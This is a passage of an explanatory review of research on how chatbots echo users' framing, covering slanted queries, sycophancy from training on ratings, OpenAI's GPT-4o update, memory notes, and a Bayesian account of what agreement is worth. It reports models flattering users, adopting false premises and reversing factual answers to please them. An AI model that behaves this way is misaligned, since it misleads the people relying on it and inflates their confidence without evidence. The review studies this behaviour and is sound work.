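Sharma and colleagues then took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average result was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave references. Since people made between three and four queries each, the difference between web search and either chatbot is about half a query per person.

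The chatbot's users wrote longer and more expressive queries than people type into a search engine. One of them, asking about student debt, described college as "disgusting overpriced and greedy" and asked whether that wasn't the real issue.

Still, attitudes hardly changed in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. The tools were neutral, and the balanced documents behind them may have offset the slanted questions. The only sign of an effect came when participants read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, web searchers agreed with the supporting article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.79 points for people who used the chatbot without references and 1.89 for those who used the version with them. The gap in trust was also larger among chatbot users, but the difference from web searchers was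 clear only for the version with references.

Web searchers were also selective, but at a later stage, when they clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. The 1.5% figure therefore makes web search look more even-handed than it was. Chatbot users have no list of articles to choose from, so they make most of their choices when they write the question.

### When the system takes sides

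Sharma and colleagues next made the chatbot itself biased. For some participants, they instructed it to lean towards the user's view and had it draw only on documents that were neutral or agreed with the user. For others, it leaned against the user. The paper gives the number of participants as 213 in its introduction but 223 in its methods, where the group sizes add up to the higher figure. The neutral group was the 75 people who had used the chatbot in the first experiment.

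| Average result | Chatbot agreed with user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot opposed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view minus queries against | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Shift in attitude towards the user's own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for the user's view minus sentences against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the friendly article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
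| Extra trust in the friendly article | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| How much more extreme the friendly article seemed | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 |

The difference in queries is by far the clearest result. An agreeable chatbot nearly tripled the slant of people's questions compared with the neutral one, and increased their agreement with the friendly article. The differences in attitude, trust and perceived extremeness are in the same direction, but each is at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The comparison with the neutral group is also weaker because that group took part in a separate, earlier experiment.

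A chatbot that argued against users did little to balance their questions. It may have balanced their essays, but the difference from the neutral group was borderline. People seem to have used the material the chatbot gave them without becoming more curious about the other side.

Users also had trouble noticing a bias in their favour. Those with the opposing chatbot rated it as biased against them, but those with the agreeable one rated it only slightly more favourable to their side than the neutral group rated theirs, and the difference wasn't significant.

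The chatbot's answers appear to have shaped the questions that followed. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. A query like this combines what the user believes with what the chatbot has just offered. *The Power of Framing* (2025) reports a similar pattern in web search. In an experiment that tracked people over several rounds of searching, their own earlier queries had the strongest influence on what they searched for next, but the headlines they had just seen also had some influence.

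*AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes a more recent experiment of the same kind, on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers separately varied which side the AI's search results favoured and how much the AI flattered the user. One-sided information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller one. Both had less effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting, which fits the idea that slanted answers influence users most when they have little other information.

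### Newer chatbots

Leung and Urminsky's chatbot experiment and Sharma and colleagues' two experiments all used models from 2023. Leung and Urminsky's participants read a single reply and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Sharma and colleagues' participants spent about twenty minutes on a topic the researchers had picked. None of these experiments shows what happens when someone takes their own question to a current chatbot and returns to it for weeks.

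Some early AI search tools rewrote slanted questions. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing, which then ran on GPT-4, changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Bing did this inconsistently, and when they repeated their caffeine experiment on it with 296 people, they again found the effect of opposite search terms. The rest of their 21 studies tested remedies.

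*The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that people use a chatbot to support a belief. In the experiment, 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no extra source of information. The researchers had induced certain beliefs in them beforehand, so these beliefs can't have come from earlier reading. People with the chatbot were able to confirm and strengthen the induced beliefs, even though the chatbot wasn't biased.

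Better models don't necessarily help, because people can narrow their search before the model does anything. In the live-events experiment described earlier, people who searched by chat asked mainly for what they already had in mind. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* reports no significant difference in that experiment between an older model and GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. A visible menu did help, as people with both chat and the usual filters valued the event they chose about 22% more than people with only chat.

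Slanted wording can change a model's answer even when the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of clinical trials and more than 6,000 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models got the same positive question twice. Wording therefore accounted for about four points of disagreement, and ordinary inconsistency for far more. The gap grew to nearly eight points in four-message conversations in which a simulated patient became increasingly sure about the treatment.

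Yun and colleagues chose the documents themselves, but a chatbot connected to the web has to find its own. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots take most of the words in their first web query from the conversation and only a few from the model's knowledge. A user's slant can therefore enter a search she never sees.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI systems a question, a wrong hypothesis about the answer, and a collection of documents with balanced evidence for the wrong answer and the right one. The hypothesis lowered accuracy by amounts that varied widely between systems, up to 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly went wrong in what their searches retrieved, while Qwen3-Next mostly went wrong in which of the retrieved documents it opened. Others opened the documents and still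 reached the wrong answer. When the user's hypothesis was correct, it generally made the systems more accurate, so a tool that ignored all its users' suggestions would lose that benefit.

### Leading questions in real conversations

Slanted questions are common outside the laboratory, at least about health. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 conversations in which people asked chatbots for health information. They looked for leading questions about treatment, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition, rather than which drug would be best. These made up about 23% of the messages that asked about treatment and appeared in about a third of the conversations with at least one such message. Many came after the user had asked something else about treatment, so a study of opening questions alone would miss them.

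A leading question is harmless if it names a good treatment. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these questions. One judged 26 to be about inappropriate treatments and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18. Several questions asked what dose to take of a supplement or herb that isn't an accepted treatment for the condition. Asking about the dose assumes that the remedy works, and so does answering with only a number.

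The conversations come from public collections, some of them years old, and Paruchuri and colleagues had no record of what the users believed beforehand. A patient who asks whether a certain drug will work may already believe it will, or may have just been prescribed it and have no opinion.

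## Why does a model return the framing it is given?

It is possible to answer a slanted question without accepting its framing. If a customer asked a pharmacist for the right dose of a useless herb, the pharmacist would probably explain first that it doesn't work. Chatbots sometimes do this too, but they often accept the question's framing. The causes lie in how language models produce text, how they are trained, and what a chatbot stores about its user.

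### Continuing the text

A language model continues the conversation so far, so a leading question makes some answers more likely than others. Du gives the example of a user asking "Why is the theory X definitely true?" Writing that opens with such a question usually goes on to defend X, so the model is likely to do the same. Du adds that if most writing on a subject takes one side, the model's training data also contains few examples of the objections.

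Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested how a stated opinion affects the answers of seven small open models. They gave the models exam questions with four options, then repeated the questions with an opening sentence that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. The lowest rate for any model was 46.6%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

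Three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) were trained only to continue text, with no later training on human ratings, so text prediction alone can produce something like agreement. These models may have copied a letter from the prompt. But copying can't fully explain the results for all seven, because "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe", although both versions contained the letter. Agreement hardly changed with whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

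Wang and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 32. At each layer they worked out the scores that the model would have given the four options if it had stopped there, and then calculated for each option x

DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

The result is 1 for the option the model ranks highest at a given layer and 0 for the one it ranks lowest. Without an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer took the lead at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a clear lead, and the user's wrong answer scored higher from about layer 19. The opinion seems to stop the model from settling on the right answer at all, although the paper's title suggests that the model finds the truth and then discards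 it.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers took Llama's internal state from a run without the opinion and put it into a run with the opinion. Agreement with the wrong answer fell by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where the answer is nearly finished, so we can learn little from the experiment about how the opinion took effect in earlier layers.

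### Following instructions

Developers also train chatbots to do what users ask, and a request for help with an idea can look like a request to support it. When the woman planning the bicycle shop types "help me with my subscription plan", she may want a better plan, a sales pitch or an honest opinion.

*Confirming Our Biases?* separates the effect of an instruction from that of an opinion alone. Mudar Adas and three colleagues wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion and World War II to gravity and DNA. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, then asked a yes-or-no question and requested a brief explanation. Half the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view, while the other half gave no such instruction. The team varied whether the user held a belief or its opposite, and whether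 the user "believed" or "thought" it. They sent every prompt ten times to each of six models.

The researchers scored the answers against a baseline of 50%. Suppose a user believes that gravity makes objects fall toward Earth, and asks whether it does. The obedient answer is yes if she has asked for support and no if she has asked for a challenge. A model that ignores the instruction and sticks to the facts will answer yes both times, so it will be obedient one time out of two and score 50%. A model that always obeyed would score 100%. The same reasoning applies to the prompts without an instruction, where they counted how often the answer matched the stated belief.

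| Model | Followed an instruction to support or challenge | Matched the user's belief when there was no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |

Instructions had a large effect on every model, even on settled facts. The models obeyed 63% of the time on whether DNA carries genetic information, 68% on gravity, and 75% on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In half of the triangle prompts, obeying meant contradicting the textbook answer, so an overall rate of 75% means that the models contradicted it in at least half of those. Some defended this by pointing out that the angles add up to a different total on a curved surface, which is true but is not what most people who ask about triangles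 have in mind.

Stating a belief without giving an instruction had little effect. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano were clearly above 50%, and by topic the effect was clear only for climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and World War II. Wang and colleagues found that opinions had a much stronger effect, but their models were far smaller and their exam questions were harder. A model is less likely to follow a user's opinion about gravity than about an exam question it can barely answer.

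Three of the six models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Changing this setting from medium to high made no systematic difference. The team did not test these models with reasoning switched off.

### A fault or a service?

A model that follows the instruction "support my view" may be responding appropriately. A student preparing for a debate, for example, wants the best case for her side, and a chatbot that gave a balanced answer instead would be less useful to her.

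But these prompts asked for both reasons on one side and a yes-or-no answer. A model could have given the best available reasons to doubt that gravity pulls objects down and still answered that it does. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, a model helps the user by giving the one-sided reasons she requested, but it is at fault if it changes its answer to match them. Abortion has no settled answer, but a user who reads "yes, it is totally justified" may mistake it for the model's assessment when her own instruction determined the answer.

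Requiring a yes or no probably makes the models look worse than they are in ordinary use, where they can give a longer answer. The models declined to choose in at most 11% of cases on any topic, most often on abortion and LGBT rights. Most users also don't give such explicit instructions. Adas and colleagues expect real requests to fall between their two conditions, as with a question that begins "don't you think".

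### Training on ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy. The team took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data, each with a record of which reply a rater had preferred. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. A match with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

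Human raters can't read every reply a chatbot produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their ratings, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested the rating model used for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It rated a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

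People also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters in this test didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't rewarding replies for flattering them. They had no internet access and couldn't always tell which reply was right. Raters can therefore favor agreement because a false reply is convincing, as well as because people enjoy being told they are right.

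The ratings were only part of the cause. Claude 2 already showed sycophancy before this stage of training, and only some kinds increased during it.

More recent work also suggests that ratings play a smaller role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

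Raters often favored agreement most when the user was right. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favor of agreement grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. So the effect of ratings depends on who gives them and what they are rating. Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a model trained on their ratings could learn to agree with users more generally.

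Developers can also use an AI model as the rater, and its grading instructions can accidentally encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write such instructions for values like supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

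The team then trained a small Llama model on 20 of these values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the instructions promoted the value, compared with 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update

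The best-known case of training that made a model too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

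The tests before release didn't catch this. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. OpenAI had used users' approval both as a training reward and as a reason to release the update. Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

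This is the company's own early assessment, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. But the assessment fits the finding that some groups of raters reward agreement much more than others do.

### Accepting what a question assumes

A user can also pass a mistake on to a chatbot without stating an opinion. In another test, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems and checked that five chatbots could each name the right poet. They then wrote 300 requests for an analysis of one of the poems, each crediting it to the wrong poet. One, for example, credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The chatbots often analysed the poem as the wrong poet's work without mentioning the right one.

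All the causes described so far may contribute here. The wrong name is already in the text, the user has asked for an analysis, not a check of the author, and a correction may seem unhelpful to a rater. The chatbots in this test date from 2023, but any chatbot that is asked the shop owner's question about why customers like subscription plans can likewise either answer it or question its premise.

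### Long conversations and stored memories

Long conversations can lead a model to mirror its user, but length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a long series of unrelated science and coding questions before testing them, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points. An equally long conversation that revealed an invented user's character and views increased it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the test question came from a different invented user.

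A one-paragraph profile of the user had a larger effect. When placed directly before the question, it increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

Real users' conversations have a similar effect, but it is less consistent across models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with either a student's conversation or a short profile drawn from it. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to find no fault with the person asking, Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely, and GPT 4.1 Mini was 16% more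 likely. Llama 4 Scout was affected by the full conversations instead, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

On political topics, the two models that Jain and colleagues tested did not reflect a student's views more unless they could infer them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal details made replies to posts from the same forum more comforting and more hedged, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. On a set of open-ended questions, personal details made replies less likely to accept it.

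Stored memories can mislead a model in a way that a full conversation does not. A memory system saves short notes from one conversation and adds them to later ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it adopted that misconception. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

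| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(The first row isn't zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.)

Bensal and colleagues think the notes do more harm than the conversation because they record the user's belief but not the chatbot's reply. On the moral questions, Mem0 reduced each conversation to between one and two notes. Mem0's results were almost the same whether the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the user's mistake or criticised it. But if the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Notes of correct beliefs also helped models correct their own errors, so a system that forgot everything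 would lose that benefit.

Bensal and colleagues used artificial conversations. Developers add these three memory systems to their own products, so ChatGPT's built-in memory may work differently. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested ChatGPT's memory on GPT-4o with invented users. Repeating a user's political statements up to ten times left nothing in memory. But after a discussion in which the user gave reasons, ChatGPT stored a note that began "Strongly supports abortion rights" and summarised the user's arguments.

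They then asked about other subjects in new conversations. ChatGPT wrote more about democracy and global matters for the user with typically Democratic views, and more about the economy and local matters for the one with Republican views. This was a small test, and the researchers compared the answers mainly by reading them. *PersistBench* (2026) adds that models may also defer to notes about a user's identity or claimed expertise.

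If a chatbot has memory, a user's earlier framing can affect an answer even when her new question is neutral. A month after her first conversation, the shop owner might ask only how repair shops should charge. If the chatbot has stored a note that she believes in subscriptions, her view is part of the text it continues.

### Newer models

Developers have reduced sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's own tests, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, although overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies became slightly more common. The card also rates Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models as better aligned overall.

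Outside tests of slightly older models show large differences between them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, models agreed 34.2% of the time with users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% of the time with users who sounded open to it.

A model that rarely adopts a user's mistakes in a fresh conversation may do so more often once it has a memory. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's mistake 1.6% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation and 40.2% of the time when given notes from the memory tool Mem0.

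## How can agreement raise confidence without adding evidence?

A chatbot that adopts its user's mistakes also agrees with her when she is right, so she can't tell from its agreement alone whether she is right. How much its agreement should raise her confidence depends on how often it would have agreed if she had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact.

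The rule is simplest with odds. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. To take account of a response, multiply:

odds after the response = odds before the response × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the response is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the response is an agreement,

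likelihood ratio = P(agrees | claim true) / P(agrees | claim false).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however warmly the chatbot agrees.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose the owner of the planned bicycle shop thinks her subscription plan is as likely to fail as to work, so the odds are 1 to 1. She shows it to an experienced shopkeeper who agrees with 90% of the plans that would work and 30% of those that would fail. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, and she should be 75% confident. If two more critics like him agree independently, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, and she should be 96% confident.

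Suppose she asks a chatbot instead, and it agrees with 95% of the plans that would work and 90% of those that would fail. It agrees with slightly more of the good plans than the shopkeeper does, but its likelihood ratio is only 95/90, or about 1.06.

| Independent agreements | Confidence after the critics agree | Confidence after the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 75% | 51% |
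| Two | 90% | 53% |
| Three | 96% | 54% |

She would need about twenty independent agreements from this chatbot to match one from the shopkeeper. If she uses the shopkeeper's ratio for the chatbot, three agreements will raise her confidence to 96% when it should be 54%.

An objection from the same chatbot would be much stronger evidence than its praise. It objects to 5% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, so an objection halves the odds and should lower her confidence from 50% to 33%. Before she asks, the likely small gain in confidence and the unlikely larger loss balance exactly. People who interpret evidence correctly can't expect it, on average, to make them more confident. But if she treats the chatbot's answers as if they came from the shopkeeper, she will end up about 70% confident on average, because the chatbot nearly always agrees.

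The chatbot's reasons are weak evidence if it could have given equally good ones for charging by the repair, but she can check some reasons for herself. If the chatbot mentions that a shop in the next town has sold subscriptions for five years, and she phones the shop and confirms this, she has evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot's tendency to agree.

### Measured agreement rates

The rates in the example are invented, but researchers have measured real ones for a related task. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check model-written comments on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had marked many of the comments as valid or invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

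A model with exactly those two rates would accept 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, so its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 96/75, or 1.28. That approval would raise a 50% probability that a comment is valid to only 56%, whereas a rejection would lower it to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at spotting invalid comments. It accepted 83.8% of valid comments and rejected 53.5% of invalid ones, so its approval would raise the same 50% probability to 64%.

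Because rejections were rare and informative, the researchers did better by giving them extra weight. Counting a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 models rejected it caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% by majority vote. The models date from 2025 or earlier. They were judging another model's work, and might be more or less lenient with a user's own opinion.

The ratio also depends on the question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao models. When the user stated a false belief about the answer, the share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. No model changed more than 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's wrong answer. A chatbot's agreement on factual questions like these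 is therefore evidence that the user is right.

The model's agreement was much weaker evidence where the model had no firm answer. On questions that Qwen had first answered with "uncertain", the user's false belief led it to the wrong answer 56.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern on moral questions in tests of recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user's contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on questions where the model had given mixed answers when asked repeatedly than on questions where it had always given the same answer. People tend to want a second opinion on questions with no obvious answer, and a chatbot's agreement may be worth least on those questions.

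Even a model's change of answer can be evidence for or against the user's claim, depending on the model. Huang and Zhang had a user dispute answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When Sonnet concedes such a point, the user is probably right, but a concession from Haiku is slight evidence that the user is wrong, although the two conversations may look exactly the same.

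### Many agreements, few votes

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the example of the three critics, is correct only if the responses are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one response doesn't help us predict the next. Responses from three shopkeepers are nearly independent if each has run their own business, but not if all three have read the same magazine article.

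Repeated agreement within one conversation is far from independent, because a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Huang and Zhang measured this effect using moral questions on which a model sometimes gave one verdict and sometimes the other. They put its less common verdict into the conversation as its earlier answer, then asked again without any pressure from the user. On average, the nine models changed the verdict only 53% as often as they would have if answering afresh. When the earlier answer included a written justification, that figure fell to between 37% and 40%.

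If the chatbot has praised the shop owner's plan at length and she asks it again, its second yes partly repeats the first. A fresh conversation removes this problem, but the same model still tends to make the same mistakes each time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to pick the better of two replies, sampled several votes from each model, and calculated how strongly the errors in those votes were correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Forecasts of majority-vote accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by about eight percentage points on that test, while forecasts that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one.

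Asking models from different companies helps, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people and used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

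effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of models and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring it above about 2.6. By the same formula, five votes from one of the Qwen3 models in the other experiment are worth about 1.05.

Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine models gave the same answer, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. People also disagree about some of these sentence pairs, so the majority view is an imperfect measure of truth. Still, a user who asks nine chatbots about her plan and gets nine endorsements should count them as about two independent opinions. *Evidence Integration in Large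 Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents that share a model family or source material. It adds that another system's mistake is most dangerous when it is already plausible to the model receiving it.

### Examples drawn from a guess

A chatbot can also mislead through its choice of examples, without expressing agreement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this affects a user who has no confirmation bias and follows Bayes' rule exactly.

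The user starts with some data, d₀, and considers several hypotheses that might explain them. Her belief in each hypothesis h is p(h | d₀). She picks one, h*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot which one she picked. If the chatbot ignores h* and replies with a new example from the real world, she updates her beliefs and repeats the process. Over many rounds, she comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts these examples. If she is considering the true hypothesis, she ends up certain of it.

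A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d₁, from the user's hypothesis. In other words, it gives her the kind of thing she would see if h* were true. She takes this for an observation of the world and updates as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ that she is considering.

Batista and Griffiths then average over every hypothesis she might have picked and every example the chatbot might have given. The overall chance that the chatbot gives d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), which is also the denominator of her update. The two cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. A large group of such users would therefore learn nothing on average, however long they talked to the chatbot.

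Each individual, though, becomes more and more certain. Imagine 100 prospective shop owners who each think it equally likely that cyclists prefer subscriptions or prefer to pay by the repair. Suppose 60% of the stories they could hear would be about happy subscribers if cyclists preferred subscriptions, and 40% if cyclists preferred to pay by the repair. Fifty of the owners tell the chatbot that they favour subscriptions. Thirty of them hear about a happy subscriber and become 60% confident in subscriptions, while twenty hear the opposite and drop to 40%. Of the fifty who say they favour paying by the repair, twenty rise to 60% and thirty drop to 40%. The average belief in subscriptions across all 100 is still 50%, but each group's average has moved slightly towards what its members told the chatbot.

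If each owner keeps repeating her first opinion, the fifty who favour subscriptions and the fifty who oppose them will all become almost sure they are right. The group's average confidence in subscriptions will still be 50%, but half its members will be almost sure of something false.

The derivation calculates the average by assuming that the user picks a new hypothesis each round according to her current beliefs, but its argument that individuals grow certain assumes that she keeps her first one. Both conclusions hold under either assumption. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a method in which statisticians deliberately simulate new data from their own current predictions. Each simulation settles on a definite answer, and the answers from many simulations have the same distribution as the original beliefs. A user who picks a new hypothesis each round therefore also becomes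 certain, but she may drift to a different hypothesis before she settles.

The user's only mistake is about where the examples come from. She gives a story about a happy subscriber a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. But the chatbot based its examples on her opinion, so it would have been just as likely to tell her the story if cyclists hated subscriptions, and the true ratio is 1.

### The 2-4-6 task with a chatbot

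Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The 557 participants each saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of numbers, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was "all three numbers must be even" instead of Wason's "rising numbers". Participants also couldn't propose sets of their own, so the chatbot determined what evidence they saw.

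The researchers used different system prompts to vary how the chatbot chose its sets. If someone had guessed "increases by 2", one version might show 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and another might show 2-8-14, which doesn't. A third version worked through a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version had instructions for running the game but not for choosing sets.

| How the chatbot chose its sets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
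|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the default chatbot, people became more confident although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. With random even numbers, most people still failed to find the rule, but they knew that something was wrong with their guess. A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise them and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is more than with the default chatbot, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. The result suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery.

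The contrast between random numbers and the default chatbot is very clear, both for finding the rule and for confidence, but that comparison was exploratory. The planned comparisons gave weaker results for finding the rule. The difference between sets that fit the guess and sets that broke it (8.4% and 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The difference between the default chatbot and sets that broke the guess was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The planned comparisons gave much stronger results for confidence, and the 30-point gap between sets that fit the guess and sets that broke it is very unlikely to be chance.

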